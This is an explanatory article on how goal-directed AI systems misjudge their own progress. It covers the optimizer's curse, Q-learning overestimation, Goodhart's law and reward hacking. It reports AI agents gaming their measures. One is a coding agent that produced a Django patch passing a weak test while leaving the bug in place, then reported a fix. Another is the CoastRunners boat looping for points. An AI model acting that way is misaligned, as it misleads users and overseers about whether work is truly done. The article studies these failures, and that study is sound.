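# Miscalibrated self-assessment in goal-directed AI systems and its safety implications

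## What it means for an AI system to judge its own progress

An AI system that pursues a goal needs some way to tell how well it is doing. A chess program rates the position on the board, and a coding agent runs tests on the code it has written. Self-assessment is miscalibrated when these judgements systematically differ from the actual results. Overestimates of success are the worrying kind of error. This matters for safety because people and other programs use the estimates to decide whether to accept a piece of work or check it first, and how long to leave a system running alone.

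### Goals, proxies and self-assessments

"Goal-directed" has no settled definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a sense from decision theory, in which a goal-directed system prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a narrower category, the optimizer, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching beforehand and the cap itself runs no search.

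In much of machine learning, the training procedure is an optimizer, since it searches for neural network settings that score well. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer too. If it is, its objective can differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. Both would earn the same training score, so the difference would show only in a maze with a door of another color.

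Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems both with inferring goals from a system's behaviour and with looking for them in its internals. These problems matter little to the question of how a system judges its progress, which arises whenever the trained network or the procedure around it selects among options by a score. A system can also be goal-directed without succeeding. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an agent's performance against what its capabilities allow, so an agent that makes full use of limited capabilities and still fails counts as fully goal-directed.

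The intended objective is what the designers or users want achieved, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for that objective, and a good score on it is rarely what anyone ultimately wants. For example, nobody can compute whether a program does what the user needs, so developers write a test suite and count the passes. A self-assessment is the system's own estimate or report of how well it has done, is doing or will do.

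Self-assessments come in several forms. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, the learning algorithm often keeps a value estimate, a running prediction of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. A system may also score itself on a test set, a collection of problems with known answers, and keep whichever version of itself scores highest. A language model can state a probability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ask a model before, during and after a coding task how likely an agent built on the same model is to succeed. An agent can also report its progress in words, for instance by writing that it has fixed the bug.

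*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three forms of confidence in a language model: the probabilities it assigns internally to the words it produces, the number it gives when asked how confident it is, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model's internal probabilities may match its accuracy well even when its stated percentages do not, and a user normally sees only the text, not the internal probabilities.

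Self-assessment is harder to trust when the judge is part of the system it judges. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent with two parts. One forms beliefs, and the other acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, it can improve its apparent progress by fooling the part that forms beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant present this as a straw design and concede that treating the parts as separate agents is not very realistic, but it shows how one part of a system can come to manipulate the estimate of its own progress.

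### Two errors in one coding task

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose a user gives it a bug report and a copy of the software. The agent produces a patch (a set of edits), and a test suite determines whether the patch counts as a success. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks from open-source projects, with the tests hidden from the agent. The agent's estimate that its patch will pass is distinct from the test result (the proxy), and both are distinct from whether the program now does what the user asked (the intended objective).

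The agent can misjudge whether the hidden tests will pass. It can usually run tests of its own, but passing them is weaker evidence than it seems. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines the first passing self-test in 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B. In 52% of the runs, the agent had tested the file or module that the hidden tests belong to, yet 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. Where the agent had run only its own script, 40% failed. An agent that treated its first pass as proof would therefore often be wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to estimate their probability of success, the estimates were well above the actual success rates.

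The agent can also be right about the tests while the program fails the user. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case in Django, a framework for building websites. An output object's flush command, which should immediately output any text held in memory, did nothing. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B left that command ineffective, made every write operation flush instead, and reported a fix. The official test writes a line, calls flush, writes another line, and checks only that a flush happened at some point. The test passed because the writes had caused one.

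Calling flush still did nothing, and output objects that can write but have no flush command, which had worked before, now produced an error. The agent's estimate agreed with the proxy, but the proxy did not accurately measure the intended objective. A correct patch from another model, Devstral, passed the same test, so passing it did not show whether a patch was correct.

That is one bug, and Gao makes no claim about how common such cases are. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a rate for patches that passed all the tests in SWE-bench Verified. An auditor wrote new tests for each patch, and a new test counted only if the patch failed it and the project's reference solution passed it. The new tests overturned 26.8% of the patches. Using the reference solution as the standard of correctness is a little strict because, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, a patch can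 meet the requirement and still differ from what the developers wrote.

The gap is larger when the standard is whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source projects review patches from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for noise in their decisions, which was considerable, as they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some rejections were for poor style, which might not have mattered to a user who only wanted the bug fixed, so part of the gap depends on whose objective is used. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and METR warns that newer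 models might do better.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. An agent that was confident in a working patch would look overconfident if one of these tests rejected it.

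The accuracy of a self-assessment depends on the outcome it is measured against, and that outcome is usually a proxy. If a coding agent estimates a 70% chance of success on every task and passes the tests 70% of the time, its estimate is exactly right as a prediction of test results. But if only half of the passing patches satisfy the user, the success rate that matters is 35%, and the agent's estimate is double the true figure.

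### Measuring stated confidence

A set of stated probabilities is calibrated when it agrees with observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Overconfidence is the amount by which the average stated probability of success exceeds the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Researchers measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

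Calibration is different from discrimination, as an example with two agents shows. Each agent attempts ten tasks and succeeds on five. Agent A estimates a 50% chance of success on every task, so it is calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish successes from failures. Agent B estimates 90% on each task it goes on to complete and 80% on each one it goes on to fail, so its estimates distinguish the two but are poorly calibrated.

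| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated probability | 50% | 85% |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 35 points |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.325 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated and its numbers are useless for choosing which tasks to check. Agent B ranks the tasks perfectly, but its probabilities run far too high overall. (Strictly, 90% is slightly low for tasks that all succeeded. The trouble is the 80% on tasks that all failed.)

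Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For agent B, half the predictions have a gap of 0.1 and half have a gap of 0.8, so the ECE is 0.45. This result depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, split at 50%, all ten of B's predictions fall into the same bin and the ECE drops to 0.35, although the agent hasn't changed. Agent A illustrates a worse weakness, which is that a system can reach an ECE of zero by giving its overall success rate every time.

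The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. The expected score is lowest only when the stated probabilities match the true ones, so inflating them above the true ones makes it worse. Because the score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, it can still rank agents in an order that looks odd. Here it favours A, whose stated probabilities carry no information about individual tasks.

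Which agent is preferable depends on how its confidence ratings are used. A rule that accepts any work rated above 70% accepts all five of B's failures and nothing from A. But someone with a record of B's past results could raise the threshold to 85% and sort B's work without a mistake. No such adjustment would sort A's work correctly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, because inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Their objection is fair where users read the raw percentage, but less so where someone can correct it. Guo and colleagues found that a one-parameter correction often worked well for image and text classifiers. But it has to be fitted on examples with known outcomes, and for many tasks the only known outcomes are results on a proxy.

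A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. In one comparison by Guo and colleagues, a small, older image classifier's confidence was close to its accuracy, while a much deeper and more accurate network was clearly overconfident. This is partly because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident about them.

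### Goodhart's law

A proxy that tracks the intended objective may stop tracking it once a system optimises the proxy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a pattern found in past data is likely to collapse when policymakers start using it to steer the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses.

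The regressional mechanism, also known as the optimizer's curse, can arise from random error alone. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the option with the highest score also selects for large positive error, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height suggests.

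In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low at speeds beyond their design limits, so a rule that predicts damage from measured wind fails in the worst storms.

The causal mechanism occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. For example, people carry umbrellas more often when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

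In the adversarial mechanism, another agent with different aims exploits the proxy. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four types of Goodhart failure tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. So a proxy that has held up under mild optimisation may later fail for an unrelated reason. The Django patch passed without strong optimisation because the test already had a gap. But training an agent on tests like that one would reward every faulty patch that passes.

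### The eight cases

The following eight cases each show a different point at which the estimate, the proxy and the intended objective can diverge. The first is a theorem in decision analysis, which comes first because it shows how unbiased estimates can lead to overestimates even without learning. The second is a boat-racing agent with a badly specified reward. The third is language models trained against a reward model, where the proxy is a learned prediction of human approval. The fourth is systems that revise themselves and keep the changes that raise their own score. The fifth and sixth concern coding agents, one on predicting success and the other on reporting work that the agent did not do. The seventh compares training that rewards only correct answers with training that also scores confidence. The eighth is a mathematical model of a robot deciding whether to leave its off switch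 working, where too much confidence can deprive a human of the chance to intervene.

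## Choosing the option with the highest estimate

A system can overrate its own plans even when its estimates are unbiased. This happens when it estimates the value of several options, with some error each time, and chooses the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option is then worth less, on average, than its estimate. Smith and Winkler wrote for decision analysts, who advise companies on investments, but their argument applies to anything that chooses this way, including a program choosing moves in a game, which may do so thousands of times.

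### Why the highest estimate is too high

An estimation method is unbiased if its errors average zero. For an investment truly worth $10 million, an unbiased method may give $8 million one time and $13 million another, but over many tries it averages $10 million. Suppose an analyst uses such a method once on each of several investments and ranks them by estimate. An investment is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high, so ranking first is evidence that the estimate is too high.

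The proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, since otherwise the best option would be the pick. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased. And no option, including the pick, is truly worth more than the best one. Therefore:

average estimate of the pick ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the pick

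The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value. It is greater than zero if errors sometimes give another option a higher estimate than the best one.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is below 0 half the time, so all three are below 0 one time in eight. The other seven times, the highest estimate is above 0 and the chosen option looks better than it is. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high.

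More options make it worse, though the growth is slow:

| Number of options, all truly worth 0 | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

For M options and normal errors with standard deviation σ, the expected disappointment is at most σ√(2 ln M). *QSIM* (2026) applies this bound to teams of learning agents, where each added agent multiplies the number of options. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions.

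These figures assume independent errors. If the analyst used the same wrong exchange rate for every project, all the estimates would rise or fall together, and the mistake would not change which project was chosen.

The curse also weakens when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler spaced three true values evenly and left the noise at 1. An error in their simulation made the published disappointments too small, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives the right ones:

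| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment | As printed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

With a gap of 1, the analyst chooses the best option nearly three times out of four but still overestimates the chosen option by about half a standard deviation.

### Shrinking the estimates

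Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with what the analyst knew beforehand. Suppose that the true values of such options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the errors have standard deviation e. Then the analyst should move each estimate toward m:

adjusted estimate = m + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (estimate − m)

Suppose investments of a certain kind are worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the errors in estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $4 million. The weight on an estimate is then 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2, so an estimate of $20 million for one investment shrinks to $12 million. If a more careful study of a second investment had an error standard deviation of only $1 million, the weight would be 0.8, and an estimate of $14 million would shrink only to $13.2 million.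 The second investment now ranks first, although its raw estimate was $6 million lower.

Adjusting the estimates removes the disappointment because the new figures are right on average for the set of estimates the analyst has, so they stay right on average whatever rule the analyst uses to choose among them. The raw estimates are right on average for a given true value, which the analyst doesn't know. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents the adjustment as a straightforward solution. One reader objected that it wasn't obvious which prior (the values of m and s) to use.

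The analyst can often estimate m from the average of the estimates, but s is harder. In the first example, the estimates have a variance of 20, of which 4 comes from real differences between investments and 16 from error. The analyst can observe only the total, so the spread of the estimates wouldn't reveal a mistake about how it divides. An analyst who believed the errors had a standard deviation of $2 million instead of $4 million would attribute 4 of the 20 to error and 16 to real differences. The weight would then be 0.8, and the analyst would shrink the $20 million estimate to $18 million, when the project's expected value was $12 million.

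### When the curse changes the choice

In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) points out that the optimizer may be making good decisions even when a naive estimate of their value is too optimistic. In the example with a gap of 1, the chosen option is worth about 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for an option drawn at random. If all the options share the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage applies the same weight to each, so their order doesn't change and the option with the top estimate is still the best pick. A program that could only rank the options, without estimating their values, would make the same choices and would have no estimates that could prove too optimistic.

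But people and programs do use the number. Suppose the three options worth 0 are plans an agent could carry out, and the agent could instead hand the task to a person, which is worth 0.5 for certain. Handing it over is always better, but the highest of the three estimates is above 0.5 about two-thirds of the time, so an agent that trusts its raw estimates will usually keep the task.

The agent goes wrong here because the estimates for its own plans contain errors and the value of the alternative doesn't. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on an idea of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a more extreme example of unequal errors. Five options are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good options will be about $12, and at least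 one bad option has a higher estimate than that about 90% of the time. The highest estimate overall averages nearly $100, but always choosing the option with that estimate loses about $17 on average, while choosing at random would lose only $5.

Shrinkage solves this if the assumed prior and error sizes are right. The ten true values have a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, which gives a weight of 0.98 to the precise estimates and 0.02 to the noisy ones. A bad option would then need a raw estimate of about $770 to rank above the good ones, which is almost impossible. But if the chooser wrongly believes that all ten estimates have errors of $2, every weight is 0.98, the order doesn't change, and a bad option is chosen as often as before. Arbital warns more generally that a search over very many options will tend to find those for which the prior or the noise estimate is wrong. Shrinkage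 is therefore least reliable in large searches, where the curse is strongest.

Yudkowsky's "Goodhart's curse" applies the argument to errors in the proxy itself. Suppose a system maximises a proxy U that people chose to stand for what they value, V. Even if U is right on average, a search for the highest U will favour outcomes where U is too high. The system can therefore find loopholes without looking for them, because loopholes score well on U.

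Better measurement doesn't solve this problem, because a system that learns to predict U perfectly eliminates the errors in its own estimates but is still subject to every error in U. According to Arbital, the problem is likely to worsen as systems become more capable, because they can search more options and find smaller flaws. One proposed safeguard, studied using the off-switch model, is to keep the system uncertain about its objective.

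The damage from Goodhart's curse depends on how the proxy relates to the objective, and according to Arbital, nobody has yet set out the exact conditions convincingly. If both are normally distributed and positively correlated, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best choice in expectation, an observation Arbital credits to Scott Garrabrant. Maximising smiles as a proxy for happiness could go much worse, because the outcome with the most smiles might consist of microscopic smiley faces and no happy people. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the normal case is regressional and the smiley faces are closer to extremal. A system with only the regressional problem will get less than it estimated but still gain from optimising harder, whereas the extremal problem can make further optimisation harmful.

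### The same bias inside a learning program

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from 1989, keeps an estimate called a Q-value for every action in every situation, or state. The Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that is three steps away is worth 0.95³, or about 0.86.

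The program starts with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them as it goes. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then computes a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q-value of any action in s′)

and moves the old Q-value for s and a part of the way toward it. The program doesn't have to wait to see how the whole game turns out, because it takes the rest from its own estimate for the next state. Learning one estimate from another in this way is known as bootstrapping.

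The Q-values are the program's self-assessment, and the reward is the proxy. Overestimation here means that the Q-values are higher than the reward the program will get. Whether the reward measures what the designers wanted is a separate matter.

The highest Q-value in the next state is the optimizer's curse in miniature. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this problem years before Smith and Winkler named the curse. They considered programs that replace the table of Q-values with a neural network or another approximation, which introduces errors. If the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, and all n actions in the next state are equally good, each target is too high on average by:

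γ × ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

When one action is much better than the others, the bias can vanish. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in games where few moves are any good, and a lot in navigation, where many small movements lead to places of roughly equal value.

Bootstrapping then passes the error from state to state. Take a robot with five actions that receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1. The bias before discounting is 0.1 × 4/6, or about 0.067. In the worst case it recurs in full at every step:

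| Action | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One step earlier | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Two steps earlier | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Three steps earlier | 0.86 | 1.04 |

The second learned value is 0.95 × (1.00 + 0.067), the third is 0.95 × (1.013 + 0.067), and so on. The true values rise as the robot approaches the goal, but the learned values fall, so the robot would stay away from it. In this worst case, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail for any γ above 0.9375. In a related calculation for a 60-step route, they found that ε would have to stay below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward.

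They tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the most successful of six approximation methods, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With one of the poorer methods, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

### Separating the choice from the evaluation

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) showed that random rewards can cause overestimation even when a program has a great deal of experience and stores a separate estimate for each action in a table, with no neural network. The program in his experiment could place any of 170 roulette bets of $1, each with an expected loss of about 5 cents, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule for the size of the updates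 lowered this to about $9.60, which was still a large overestimate.

Van Hasselt distinguishes this overestimation from useful optimism. Programs are often designed to rate untried actions highly so that they will try them. The roulette program, by contrast, had already tried every bet 100,000 times, and its estimates were still all wrong.

His remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables, A and B, and learns each from different experiences. When the program updates A, it uses A to choose the action that looks best in the next state but takes that action's value from B. An overestimate in A may decide the choice, but B's error for that action is independent, so A's overestimate no longer inflates the target. The tables swap roles when the program updates B. The method can underestimate values, because the action A chooses may not be the best one. In the roulette experiment, it came close to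 the true values much faster than Q-learning, without serious underestimates.

The same idea applies to choosing among versions of an AI system. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) picks the best candidate prompt on one half of the test data and scores it on the other half. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same bias for systems that keep their best-scoring changes.

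*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) examined whether overestimation matters in large systems. It studied Google DeepMind's DQN, which combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and played Atari console games from screen pixels. The paper compared the values DQN predicted with the discounted rewards it went on to earn. DQN overestimated in all 49 games. The games were deterministic, so randomness in the environment could not explain this. The paper also proves that errors from any source can cause overestimation. If all actions in a state are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero without all being zero, at least one error is positive, so the highest estimate is too high.

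The group's alternative, Double DQN, needed only a small change because DQN already kept an older copy of its network to make training more stable. The current network chooses the action and the older copy evaluates it. The table gives scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. Standard starts are near the opening of a game, and human starts are at points taken from an expert's play.

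| | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard starts, median of 49 games | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Standard starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The untuned version used settings chosen for DQN, so comparing the first two columns is a fair test of the change itself. The tuned version also had other improvements, so its lead can't all be due to less overestimation.

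The scores also bear on Gelman's point that an inflated estimate needn't lead to a bad choice. A program that overrated every action by the same amount would play just as well, and DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overrating its prospects. But in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply. Double DQN raised the Asterix score from 70% to 180%, though it lowered the Centipede score from 63% to 21%.

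An agent can earn more reward and still have inaccurate value estimates. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, van Hasselt's Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the best action's value in the starting state was hardly more accurate.

### Learning from a fixed record

A program that overrates an action can try it, get a worse result than it predicted and lower the estimate. In many settings, though, the program can't try actions while it learns. A hospital, for example, might want a program to learn a treatment policy from past patient records without experimenting on anyone. The records may contain very few cases of some treatments, so the program's estimates of their value may be far off. Choosing the treatment with the highest estimate will then favor the treatments the program overrates most, and it gets no new data to correct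 those errors.

Researchers responded with deliberate pessimism. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data. Related methods choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value, or penalise policies that differ greatly from the one that produced the data.

In Yudkowsky's example with ten options, subtracting two standard deviations of noise from each estimate before ranking them reduces the chance of taking a bad option from about 90% to about 5%. As with shrinkage, the chooser has to know roughly how noisy each estimate is. But a pessimistic chooser will also pass over an effective treatment that doctors have rarely tried.

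### The problem in 2025 and 2026

The Atari experiments are more than a decade old, and later work has reduced overestimation but not eliminated it. Double DQN's two evaluators are an older and a newer copy of the same network, so they share many errors. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of Q-values that evaluate each other's choices, as the 2010 method did. Across 57 Atari games, this reduced overestimation and beat Double DQN's overall scores. The version with two fully separate networks overestimated least, and its estimates were usually too low. But the best median score came from the version with one network and two outputs, whose estimates remained closer to Double DQN's.

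Taking the maximum may not be the only cause of overestimation. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a feedback loop in the game Alien. When an action earns a reward, training raises its value in that state. Because the network treats similar states alike, the same action's value also rises in the next state. The program then selects that action when it computes the next target, which raises the value again. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate limits on how quickly positive and negative errors shrink. The limit is looser for positive errors, which is consistent with overestimation, but a difference between upper limits doesn't prove that the errors themselves differ in the same way.

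Outside reinforcement learning, researchers often report the inflated number as their result. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the past decade of the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies. Past data show only the outcomes of decisions people actually made. If an agency placed a refugee in one city, nobody knows whether she would have found a job in another. In all but two of the papers, researchers predicted the missing outcomes with a model and used those predictions to judge the new policy.

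To see how misleading this could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee placement programme in which no policy could do better than random assignment. The usual method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for such programmes range from 22% to 75%.

Splitting the data, so that one model chooses the policy and a second evaluates it, removes errors that come from chance in one half of the data, but not errors that both models share. Researchers often cite this split, which follows the same logic as Double Q-learning, to defend the method. But two straight lines fitted to different samples of a curved relationship will be wrong in the same places, so comparing them won't reveal the mistakes. High accuracy on held-out data isn't enough either, because those data reflect the old decisions and the new policy makes different ones.

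A safer evaluation uses only real outcomes. If past assignments were random with known probabilities, researchers can look at the cases where the old decision matches the new policy's, and give more weight to matches that were less likely. When there are many possible decisions, few cases match and the estimate is very noisy. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, therefore choose policies partly for their chance of passing such a test. They accept a smaller expected gain for a better chance of passing, which tends to keep the new policy closer to the old one.

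The simulation shows that the usual method could have yielded such estimated gains even if there were no real ones, but it doesn't show that refugee matching fails in practice. Before publishing, Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two research groups whose estimates had relied on this method. One group has since produced new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues say these do establish gains.

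## A boat-racing agent and the theory of misspecified rewards

DQN and the roulette program expected more reward than they got. A system can also fail when it predicts its reward correctly, if the reward leaves out something its designers wanted. The best-known example is an agent that learned to collect points in a boat-racing game without racing.

### The CoastRunners boat

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning.

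The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat hit them. It steered in a large circle, timing its turns to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, and a race takes two minutes. A boat that hits every target scores 300. If the three targets in the lagoon reappear every ten seconds, a boat that circles there for the whole race hits 36 targets and scores 360.

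DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is given on the way to a goal to make the task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. Roughly, a potential-based reward gives an agent points for moving closer to the goal and subtracts the same number for moving away, so a boat that returns to where it started gains nothing overall. The targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, because they rewarded the boat on every lap.

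Points were a proxy for the intended objective, which was finishing the race. OpenAI did not report how many points the agent expected to score, but even an agent that predicted its score perfectly would have favoured circling. Points were the agent's only feedback, and it scored higher than people did. Crashes and fires affected its learning only if they lowered its score. It could not have learned from its observations that it was failing, and more practice would only have made it better at circling.

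OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, or having people rate the agent's play. An agent might also learn from many other racing games that finishing usually matters, though OpenAI warned that such lessons can be wrong in a new setting. If those games give only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent may treat it as harmless where it is dangerous. Another approach, inverse reward design, has the system treat the written reward as evidence of what its designers wanted.

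### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could make things worse. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing actions. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which:

proxy reward of A > proxy reward of B, but true reward of A < true reward of B

Here the true reward stands for the intended objective, and both rewards are averages over many attempts. In CoastRunners, A could be circling and B racing. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

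Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner would prefer two clean rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because the robot can never raise its score on this proxy while leaving fewer rooms clean.

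That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while policy B always cleans the kitchen. A averages 0.5 on the proxy and B gets 0, but the owner values A at 0.5 and B at 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that proxy rewards can generally be hacked. When all policies are considered, including random ones, the only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance.

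The proof is simplest when the agent can make a weighted random choice between policies at the start and then keep to it. If a proxy is unhackable and neither it nor the true reward is constant, some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Following the best policy with probability p and the worst otherwise gives every level of expected reward in between as p varies.

Another policy might have the same true reward as the mix with p = 0.6 but the same proxy reward as the mix with p = 0.4. The mix with p = 0.5 would then have a higher proxy reward than this policy but a lower true reward, which would make the proxy hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if each policy's true and proxy rewards match those of the same mix, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. A longer proof covers policies that can't remember an earlier coin flip.

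A proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward is still hackable when the comparison is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, at least one such proxy is unhackable. The cleaning robot without randomness is an example.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference between them is tiny or no training run would ever find them. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead would get a low proxy reward and a high true one, but training won't plausibly produce that behaviour. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee for nearly every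 reward, whether hand-written or learned, but it doesn't show how often optimising these rewards does harm.

### Leaving things out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which harm is certain. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the reward covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. More of any attribute is better. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a system that keeps raising some must eventually lower others.

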